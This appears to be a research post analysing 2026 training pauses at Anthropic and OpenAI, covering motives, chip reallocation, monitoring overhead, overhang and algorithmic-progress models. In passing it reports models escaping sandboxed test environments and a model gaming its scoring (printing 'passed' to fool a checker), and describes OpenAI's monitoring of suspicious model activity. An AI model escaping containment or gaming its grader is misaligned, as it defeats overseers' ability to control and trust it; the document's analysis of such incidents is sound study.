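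### Could a safety pause be cover for something else?

Because safety is a respectable reason to stop a training run, a company might cite it even if the run had produced a disappointing model or the company needed the chips elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* questions the labs' sincerity on different grounds, accusing them of "paying lip service" to a slowdown while they continue to train and deploy new models.

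Some circumstantial evidence suggests that OpenAI was short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had strained the company's capacity. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 tier, to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a voluntary pause with staff. Nine days after the report, the company stopped some of its most demanding research.

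The shortage is still an unconvincing explanation for the pause. OpenAI can move chips from research to customers without telling anyone, and outsiders would probably never notice. Using a safety incident to conceal the move would have meant publicising a failed shutdown system while the US Senate was already investigating the company. The incident also explains the timing better, since OpenAI says the pause began on the day of the escape. A shortage is an even less plausible explanation for Anthropic's pause, because removing a few risky environments from a run is a poor way to save compute.

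Disappointing results are harder to rule out as an explanation, partly because the same fault can make a model unsafe and disappointing. When Mythos Preview learned to game its scoring, it became less trustworthy and worse at the tasks. OpenAI's abandoned run had a similar problem. According to 千龙网, the model escaped even though its training already penalised this kind of escape. Managers who cancelled that run could have cited safety honestly and also been disappointed in the model.

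The companies may also have had other motives. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. A pause made to reassure investors or employees still stops a training run as fully as one made for safety.

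Both companies say they needed the time for safety work. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused the environments to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed-off systems in which models run. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company would probably make these statements whatever its real reason, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

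Internal records could settle much of this. The most useful would be the run's test results from just before it stopped, compared with the company's forecasts. If the model was performing as well as expected, the company is unlikely to have stopped the run because of poor results. The plans for a replacement run would also help. Large changes to its size or training data that were unrelated to safety would suggest that researchers had wanted to start again anyway.

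The order in which workloads restarted would help show whether a company paused for safety or because it was short of chips. A company short of chips would resume work when new chips arrived or customer demand fell. If safety was the reason, each workload would restart when it passed its review, even if chips had been available for weeks. Anthropic's description of its gradual restart fits the safety explanation. The use of freed chips to serve customers would be weaker evidence of motive, since any sensible manager would put idle chips to use.

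Neither company has published these records. For now, the safety explanation is better supported in both cases, because each pause followed a specific incident and most work resumed after specific repairs.

| | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL in higher-risk environments and cybersecurity tests, for unreleased models | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference, for the most capable models |
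| How long | Several weeks for most RL environments, longer for some; a brief stop for internal tests | September 20 to October 1, by OpenAI's dates |
| What continued | Customer service, internal use of agents, and probably pretraining and other RL | ChatGPT, the developer service, break-out tests, and probably work on weaker models |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What ended it | New classifiers, stronger isolation and reviews of individual environments | Repairs, break-out tests and a ban on internet access in frontier training |
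| When the public learned of it | August 31, after most of the work had resumed | September 25, during the pause; news of the restart came on October 23 |
| Compute data published | None | None |

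## Where the chips can go when a training run stops

We don't have compute figures for these later pauses, so the best guide to how the chips were used is what the hardware, the contracts and the demand for computing allow. Suppose a pause frees 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two weeks. Managers could give them to other research projects, use them to serve customers, lease them to another company or leave them idle. Other research is usually the easiest choice, and some of it contributes directly to the next model.

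### How OpenAI divides its compute

How easily other work can absorb the chips depends on how much other work there is. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. Final training runs were about a tenth of research compute, and therefore only about 7 percent of all compute spending. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. They also depend on the assumption that OpenAI was spreading part of its research costs over two years. If it was spreading them over three, research compute would be $6 billion and the share of final runs slightly lower.

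By 2025, customers' share of OpenAI's compute had risen to roughly half, with research taking the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, which would mean about $8 billion for research. The 2025 estimate does not separate out final training runs, but if they still took a tenth of research compute, they accounted for about 5 percent of the company's total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so its research compute has probably grown several-fold since 2024, even if customers now take more than half.

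Given these proportions, a pause on the largest run alone would probably change a year's research compute very little. In 2024, OpenAI's other research used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, so that research would have had to grow by only 11 percent to use all the compute from those runs.

It is much harder to find other uses for the chips within a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s to 386,000, so it probably had about 200,000 in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 therefore used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. If a run uses 40 percent of the research chips, other research has to grow by two-thirds to use the freed chips, and few research teams could expand that much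 immediately. A short pause on such a run could therefore reduce the total compute used for research.

### What ties a chip to its job

Chips from a large training run are among the easiest to reuse. Training one model on thousands of chips requires fast links between them, because they exchange results at every step and the slowest chip delays the others. A scattered collection of inference chips therefore cannot take over the largest run. Generating answers needs much less communication, since a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and work alone. This means a cluster built for the largest run can do almost any other AI work.

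SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, ran into this limit with its Colossus 1 data centre. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, the company had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Although the site was a poor fit for SpaceX's own plans, the company then leased it to a competitor, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month.

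Each job needs a minimum number of chips to hold the model in memory. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so loading one copy takes 13 chips. Training the same model typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. That requires 200 H100s, not counting memory for the training examples. A block of 100,000 chips is more than enough for either job, but a smaller group of leftover chips may have enough memory to run a large model and not enough to train it.

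Chip type is a bigger obstacle for some companies than for others. Anthropic rents Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and engineers have to adapt software to each. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's compute. If a pause freed chips there, Anthropic could not immediately use them for a job it had prepared only for Nvidia's hardware.

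Security rules can matter more than any of these. In August, OpenAI required strict safeguards for Astra and for cybersecurity work on any model. One safeguard was that a single break-in must not be enough to give a model internet access. A cluster without these protections could still run an older model on ordinary programming tasks, while Astra jobs waited for space elsewhere.

### Switching to other research

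AI companies do not publish how long it takes them to move chips between uses, so the speeds below are rough estimates for a block of chips in a working data centre.

| Use | Time to switch | Main limit | Does it advance the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on another model | Hours to days | Working tasks and secure places to run code | Yes, if the methods carry over |
| Small experiments | Hours to days | Researchers with ideas ready to test | Yes, often substantially |
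| Generating training data | Hours to days | Checking that the data is good | Yes, directly |
| Evaluation and safety tests | Days, or weeks if tests need tools | Isolated environments and staff to review results | Sometimes |
| Researchers' agents | Almost at once | People to assign and check the work | Yes, indirectly |
| Customer service | Hours to days | Demand, reliability and distance from users | Little, apart from the revenue |
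| Lease to another company | Weeks to months | Contracts | No, though it may help a competitor |
| Idleness | At once | Cost | No |

RL on another model is the closest substitute for paused RL. In August, growth in other models' RL offset about 85 percent of the fall in Astra's within a week. If the paused job was pretraining, moving its chips to RL uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and only 5 to 20 percent in RL. Moving every chip from pretraining to RL could therefore cut the arithmetic done by about half, even though the number of chips in research would stay the same.

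Small experiments suit a pause with no known end date. If managers expect the pause to last one to four weeks, they will hesitate to start a job that takes a week to set up and a month to run, but a two-day experiment carries little risk. After two weeks of testing, researchers might even restart the paused run with a better training recipe, which might reduce the compute needed to reach the same result.

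A company can also use the chips to generate training data, and it can stop this work at any moment and lose only the unfinished answers. If each chip generated a hypothetical 500 tokens a second, 100,000 chips would produce about 60 trillion tokens in two weeks, four times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024. Most of that data would probably be repetitive or wrong, so the company's ability to check and filter it would limit the useful amount far more than the number of chips would. The company could use the data that passed its checks in the next training run.

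Evaluation depends less on hardware than on people and secure environments. A mathematics test can run on almost any free chip, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer system needs an isolated environment and someone to read the results. If the company paused because its isolated environments had failed, it may be unable to start the tests it most needs.

Researchers' agents can use some of the chips, and spending on these agents rose sharply during OpenAI's first pause. Willison (2026), a blogger, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily agent use stayed around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guesses that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If Astra cost more per token, the dollar figures overstate the rise in chip use. Researchers whose training runs had stopped may also have had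 more time to use agents, but the chart doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

However, agents probably could not use all the chips freed by pausing a frontier run. Suppose 1,000 researchers each used $2,000 of inference a day and then doubled their use. That would add $2 million a day at list prices. Renting 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $26 million a day at $11 per chip-hour, a typical asking price in late November. Even a sudden doubling would therefore occupy less than a tenth of the freed chips, unless the company let the agents work with much less supervision.

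### Customers who are waiting

OpenAI had enough unmet demand in 2026 to use a large block of chips for customers. Smith (2026) writes in *AI Compute Crisis*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, that outside developers were processing 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's models in March, up from 6 billion in October 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the newspaper that she spent much of her time looking for compute that would be available soon, and that the company was shelving projects because it didn't have enough.

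OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, so that it could use the compute for coding and business products. The app was to close on April 26 and the version for outside developers in September. Sora still had users, but OpenAI had a more valuable use for the chips. A company in that position would be unlikely to leave the chips from a paused run idle for long.

OpenAI's decision in September to stop accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscribers supports the same conclusion, although Siddiqui reported that cheaper plans and the developer service stayed open. Chips from a paused training run could in principle have let OpenAI accept new Pro subscribers again.

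It is less clear that serving more Pro subscribers would have been a good use of the chips. At $11 an hour, a Blackwell chip rents for about $8,000 a month, which equals the revenue from 40 Pro subscriptions at $200 each. If heavy users of Astra each needed more than a fortieth of a chip, their fees would not cover the market rent. Demand at that fixed price does not prove that these customers were worth more to OpenAI than another experiment would have been.

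A company also can't easily drop customers once the pause ends. OpenAI planned to keep Sora running for developers for about five months after the app closed, presumably because businesses had built products on it. If a company uses the chips freed by a two-week pause to serve new subscribers, it may have to disappoint them when the training run restarts. Research jobs don't create this problem, so managers who expect a short pause have good reason to prefer them.

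### Leasing the chips to another company

Leasing is slow compared with a typical pause. For example, Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceX and is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). After early 2027, 90 days' notice is enough to end the contract, but that is still more than six times as long as a two-week pause.

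Finding someone else to lease the chips also takes time. Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips from SpaceX, and in late November SpaceX was already offering them to others for early 2027. A company that expected to restart training in two weeks would gain little from negotiating a lease.

Most leading developers could not simply sublet their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and might need the owner's permission to pass it on. The owner could perhaps take the chips back and rent them out more quickly than the developer could, since it already has other customers.

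If a pause lasts six months or more, the paused company could realistically lease out its chips. AI developers have shown they are willing to rent from competitors. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029, and in July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) described similar talks between two other rivals. The paused company would no longer be using the leased chips for its own research, but another company could be using them to train a model.

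### What idle chips cost

In two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. The table shows this total multiplied by late November 2026 prices from Parekh (2026), a newsletter post in *AI* about the chip rental market.

| Chip | Price per hour | Two weeks of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, SpaceX's asking price | $10 to $12 | $336 million to $403 million |
| H200, market rate | $6.53 | $219 million |
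| H200, SpaceX's asking price for early 2027 | about $5 | $168 million |

These figures estimate what the chips' time is worth to someone. A company with an older contract may pay much less per hour, and it could not rent the chips out for only two weeks at the full market rate. But it would save almost nothing by switching them off. A Blackwell chip and its cooling need roughly 2 kilowatts, which costs 16 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than 2 percent of the rent, and the savings may go to the data centre's owner.

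Spending commitments make leaving chips idle even less attractive. If Anthropic left everything it rents from SpaceX idle for two weeks in December, it would still owe about $1.4 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $137 million a day. Since these bills stay the same whether or not the chips are used, even a mediocre experiment is easily worth the effort of switching.

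A pause can still leave some chips idle for a while. After an emergency stop, engineers may not know which jobs are safe to run, as probably happened in the first days after OpenAI shut down its container service in July. Managers might also hold a cluster ready so that a paused run can restart quickly, but they can fill it with low-priority jobs, such as evaluations, and interrupt them when the run resumes.

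The market may also become less tight. SpaceX's new Blackwell prices are 20 to 35 percent below what smaller customers were paying before, and H200 rents have fallen 16 percent from their recent peak. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers. But rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were 48 percent higher in late November than in late August, so OpenAI's September pause came while chips were becoming more valuable.

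Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices, another measure of demand, moved in the opposite direction from GPU rental prices during 2026. If customers pay less for each token while chips cost more per hour, serving customers becomes less profitable unless each chip also produces more tokens. A company might then prefer to use the chips freed by a stopped training run for research.

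In 2027 a pause might therefore leave more chips unused than the pauses of 2026 did, particularly at a startup that has rented too many. But even $5 an hour gives a leading developer with experiments waiting a strong reason to keep its chips in use.

### Safety monitoring as a use of chips

Some of the freed compute can go to monitoring, which can slow a company down long after the pause ends. OpenAI's monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When activity looks suspicious, the system sends the case to automated investigators, which use more compute to review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

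Monitoring reduces how much work a fixed number of chips can do. A company that used 100 chips to generate answers needs 120 to generate the same amount with monitoring. If it has only 100, it can generate about 83 percent as much as before (100 ÷ 120), a loss of about 17 percent.

That figure applies only where all the work is monitored inference. In general, if inference makes up a share *f* of a monitored workload's compute:

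useful output = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *f*)

The loss varies considerably between kinds of work:

| Workload | Share that is monitored inference | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or evaluations with tools | 100 percent | 17 percent |
| RL with long answers | 70 percent | 12 percent |
| RL with shorter answers | 49 percent | 9 percent |
| Pretraining | 0 | 0 |

The two RL shares are the measurements from SortedRL and Gholipour and colleagues described earlier. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the true losses could be higher or lower. The losses should also change with the models' behaviour, because a model that rarely does anything suspicious will rarely trigger the compute-intensive investigators.

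It is impossible to say how much this slows OpenAI as a whole because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out, the company has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors. If monitored inference made up 30 percent of research compute, total research output would fall by about 6 percent. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

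Monitoring can lose more output than a pause for the work it covers. A complete two-week stop loses 14 days of output. A 17 percent loss from monitoring adds up to the same amount after 84 days, and then continues. For a company whose fleet of chips is growing quickly, the loss can also be measured as a delay. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that pace the fleet grows by 20 percent in about seven weeks, which is enough to offset the 17 percent loss, so monitored work would stay about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would grow only if monitoring took a larger share of output.

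### When safety work also improves the model

Using compute for safety may slow the next model, depending on the kind of work. Monitoring makes a model safer to run but does not teach it anything. Better scoring in reinforcement learning can make a model both safer and more capable.

If the checking program for a programming task accepts any answer that prints "passed", a model can get full marks by printing that word without writing the program. Each success makes the model more likely to use the trick again. If safety researchers fix the checker, the model stops learning to cheat and starts learning programming from a task that previously taught it nothing useful. Anthropic's repairs to its broken RL environments in April probably had both benefits.

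OpenAI credits Astra's improved alignment partly to "more careful and consistent grading" during RL, along with changes to pretraining. These changes probably also made Astra more capable, but OpenAI does not report their effect on its other abilities. If the freed chips went into work like this, moving them from ordinary training to safety would not have slowed Astra's development much.

Other safety work mainly makes a release possible. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing these requests does not make Astra a better programmer, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But the company judged that it needed stronger safeguards before releasing a model with Astra's hacking abilities, so the compute used to build them brought the release closer.

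Tests are harder to classify. When OpenAI tests whether a model attacks the security systems around it, the test does not change the model. But researchers can use the result to plan the next round of training, and a good result can allow a paused run to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run only after new safety and security requirements were in place, so safety testing during the pause may have shortened the delay.

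The tools of safety research can also help with other research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, and an agent that can design and run alignment experiments could probably do the same for experiments on making models smarter. This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's August statement that it was moving compute and researchers to safety as a slowdown. If most of the compute went to monitoring, the next model probably gained little from it. If most went to better scoring or to research agents, the next model may have gained almost as much as it would have from the paused work.

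## Whether progress postponed by a pause is recovered afterwards

Freed chips can keep other research going, but the paused run still finishes late, if it finishes at all. Whether the company as a whole stays behind depends on what continued to improve during the pause. Researchers combine the two main sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

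Physical training compute is the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each operation produces, compared with an earlier method. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and the company gains as much as if it had doubled its chips.

A short voluntary pause hardly affects a company's supply of chips, because the chips it has already ordered keep arriving. The pause reduces efficiency only to the extent that it interrupts research.

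### A three-month pause in three versions

A rough calculation needs growth rates for physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's chip fleet grew almost fourfold in 2024 and about fourfold again in 2025, so it is reasonable to assume that training compute quadruples each year. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. If the share is 60 percent, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow eightfold a year. That figure is very uncertain, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

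At these rates, physical compute grows by a factor of 1.41 and efficiency by a factor of 1.68 over three months without a pause, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.38.

If only the largest run stops, research continues and may even speed up, because it can use the chips freed by the pause. If a six-month run is paused for three months halfway through, the model arrives after nine months instead of six. But the company's next run can use all the chips and methods available in month nine, so it will be more powerful than the run the company had planned for month six. The next model is therefore delayed by less than three months.

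Small experiments would continue if all large-scale training stopped, and the outcome would depend on how much researchers could learn from them. If half of algorithmic progress requires large-scale tests, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.30 during the pause instead of 1.68. A run started on the day the pause ends would then be about as good as one started four weeks earlier without a pause.

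If all research stops, chips still arrive but efficiency does not grow. A new run is then about as good as one from eight weeks earlier. The company also permanently loses 216 million chip-hours of computing time for every 100,000 chips that sit idle for 90 days.

| What stops for three months | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute for a new run | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
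| Nothing | 1.68 | 2.38 | None |
| The largest run | 1.68 | 2.38 | None for a new run, but the paused model is three months late |
| All large-scale training | 1.30 | 1.83 | About four weeks |
| All research | 1.00 | 1.41 | About eight weeks |
| All research and all chip deliveries | 1.00 | 1.00 | Three months |

As long as chips keep arriving, the remaining delay follows a simple rule:

remaining delay = length of pause × algorithms' share of progress × part of algorithmic research lost

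If research stops completely and algorithms account for 60 percent of progress, this gives 3 × 0.6 × 1, or 1.8 months. If algorithms account for 80 percent, it gives 2.4 months.

The table assumes that algorithms improve at their old rate after the pause, but researchers might catch up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with this equation:

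rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *F* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work when many people search at once. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

With φ below 1, efficiency depends on all the research effort a company has ever made. The work missed in a pause is a fixed backlog, while the company's capacity to clear it keeps growing. If that capacity quadruples every year, research that would have taken three months during the pause takes about three weeks a year later. Under this assumption, the equation implies that the algorithmic delay from a complete stop shrinks from three months to 20 days after one year and to about five days after two.

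Recovering the postponed progress depends on research capacity growing as fast as it would have without a pause. That is plausible for chips on order but less plausible for AI agents, because a company that pauses has stopped the research it uses to build better agents.

### The overhang argument

Critics of pauses often argue that progress would jump when a pause ended. They expect developers to keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause, then use all of them in the first run afterwards. They call this unused capacity an overhang. At the growth rates above, after a year without large runs, the next one could use 32 times the effective compute of the last.

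Without the pause, the company would have reached the same level of effective compute by that date, but through several intermediate models, and researchers, governments and the public would have had time to study each one. The argument is therefore mainly about the speed of the change. To show that a pause leads to more powerful models than uninterrupted training would, supporters of the argument must assume something further, for instance that the pause intensifies competition afterwards.

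The size of the jump also depends on the length of the pause. By the same calculation, a company that pauses for two weeks can start a run with only 14 percent more effective compute than when it stopped. OpenAI may have held its largest run for 39 days, which would make the increase about 45 percent. The overhang argument is therefore a serious objection to a pause of a year or more, but a weak one to the pauses of 2026.

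Even for a long pause, the argument assumes that ideas found in small experiments will work at full scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some reason to doubt this in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he describes large training runs as experiments and admits that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He adds that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. If he is right, researchers would come out of a long pause with many ideas untested at full scale and would need several large runs to find out which ones worked.

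The argument also assumes that developers keep buying chips. If they expected governments to forbid large runs for years, they would have less reason to build large training clusters. Algorithmic progress would then slow too, according to the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. But about half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, and that demand would continue. Developers who expected a pause to end soon might buy more chips to be ready for the restart. Purchases are therefore likely to fall only if companies expect a long pause and do not need the same chips for customers.

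Supporters of pauses also reply that a delay can be worthwhile even if the company later recovers all the lost progress, because it gives people time for safety work. This argument requires that researchers can do useful safety work without the next model. Pachocki writes in his essay that advances in alignment have generally been closely tied to general AI progress. For example, researchers could only monitor a model's written reasoning once models reasoned in writing. But he also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If so, time spent improving monitoring could prevent a longer stop later.

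How much a pause helps safety depends heavily on the kind of safety work being done. A pause provides the engineers and time needed to repair a test environment that a model has escaped from, but discovering how a much more capable model will behave may require building it. The pauses of 2026 were mostly for repairs, so the case for delay is stronger for them than it would be for a pause meant to solve alignment in general.

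A long pause could also limit the jump by ending gradually. For instance, a rule could allow the largest training run to double in size every three months after the restart. Companies would then have to go back to training intermediate models, whatever they had stored up during the pause. The overhang argument depends on there being no such rule or on companies evading it.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

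How much a company loses when it stops large-scale training depends on whether its staff can learn the same things in other ways. Whitfill and Wu studied a closely related question, whether AI companies can replace research compute with more research labour. Each of their 27 observations covers one year, between 2014 and 2024, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

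Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Labour and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1, and cannot replace each other at all if it is 0.

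Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, at 2.58. This suggests that a company short of compute could make up for much of the loss by adding staff. But as frontier models grow, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer experiments near their size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which they replaced compute with the number of these experiments a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more labour could not replace these experiments.

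The two results have very different implications for a pause. The table below shows how research effort changes when a company loses half its compute. Labour and compute have equal weight in the calculation for Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. The middle row uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same formula to Anthropic.

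| Assumption | Half the compute, same labour | Half the compute, twice the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | −27 percent | +15 percent |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | −27 percent | +7 percent |
| No substitution (σ = 0) | −50 percent | −50 percent |

If the bottom row is right, a company would find it hard to get around a ban on all large experiments, however many people or agents it assigned. But if it stopped only the largest run, it could use the freed chips for more experiments just below that size.

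The second estimate seems somewhat more plausible, because accounting for the size of frontier runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. However, the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though that number is the input they were trying to study. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio varied.

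The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that in 2024 OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap between them is so large that neither value of σ deserves much confidence.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. It estimates how much compute two major changes saved in training runs of different sizes. One was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes saved a larger share of compute in larger runs.

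One study concludes that better algorithms made developers who kept scaling to the frontier tens of thousands of times more efficient. Developers of smaller models gained far less from algorithms, about as much as they gained from better hardware.

This could easily mislead researchers who are limited to small tests. If a method's advantage grows fourfold when a run becomes a thousand times larger, a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 in the small test would reduce it by a factor of 6 at full size. Researchers who ran only one small test might abandon the method because the gain looked too small, though they could predict the larger gain from several small tests if they understood the pattern. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute can therefore hold back the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

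*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reached a different conclusion. It tested whether newer algorithms had changed how quickly models improve with scale, and found the effect negligible in the available data. But it fitted curves to results from many past models that differed in many ways at once, so it could have missed an effect that depends on scale. Epoch AI now thinks that a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain. It also thinks most software progress may come from better data. In that case, a pause on large runs would delay progress less, because a company can write and filter training data without them.

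Two papers from autumn 2026 address this question but do not settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats both experimental and training compute as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Whitfill and Wu on compute bottlenecks but omits these constraints from its own model.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for new experiments because experts disagree widely. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and then check which team's ideas still worked in a full-size run. Until someone does this, the assumption above that large-scale tests account for half of algorithmic progress is little more than a guess.

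### What AI agents change

The estimates of σ come from years when AI did little of the research. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its human staff worked, but by mid-August they were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

The figure counts agents' running time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so it does not mean that OpenAI's research had become four times as fast. It equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday, including time from agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. Three hours spent on a mistake add as much to the total as three hours spent on a discovery. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention.

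Estimates of the real benefit are much smaller. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. The company's overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

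Agents can reduce the progress lost to a pause if their labour can replace compute. While large runs are on hold, a company can have its agents write code, analyse old experiments and prepare the next run. If researchers mainly lack large experiments, however, the agents will soon run out of useful things to prepare. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. That would make agents less helpful during a long pause.

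The paused model may be a better research agent than the models already in use. If it would have made research 20 percent faster, the company loses about 0.6 months of research at the old pace during three months without it, even if every chip stays busy. The next model would then be built without those lost discoveries. The loss is smaller if researchers can use an early version while training is on hold, and larger if the pause also covers the company's existing agents, as OpenAI's September pause did for its most capable models.

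### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The faster period included the company's summer pause, so the finding might seem to show that pauses have little effect.

METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

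In the main calculation, a composite score based on many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress at Anthropic had also been relatively slow just before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was. Most of the METR team settled on about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

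Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to state its overall conclusions and indicate where redacted evidence mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports.

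The benefit of outside access is clearest where Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but below a factor of 2. In a private version of the same report, it said the true factor was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

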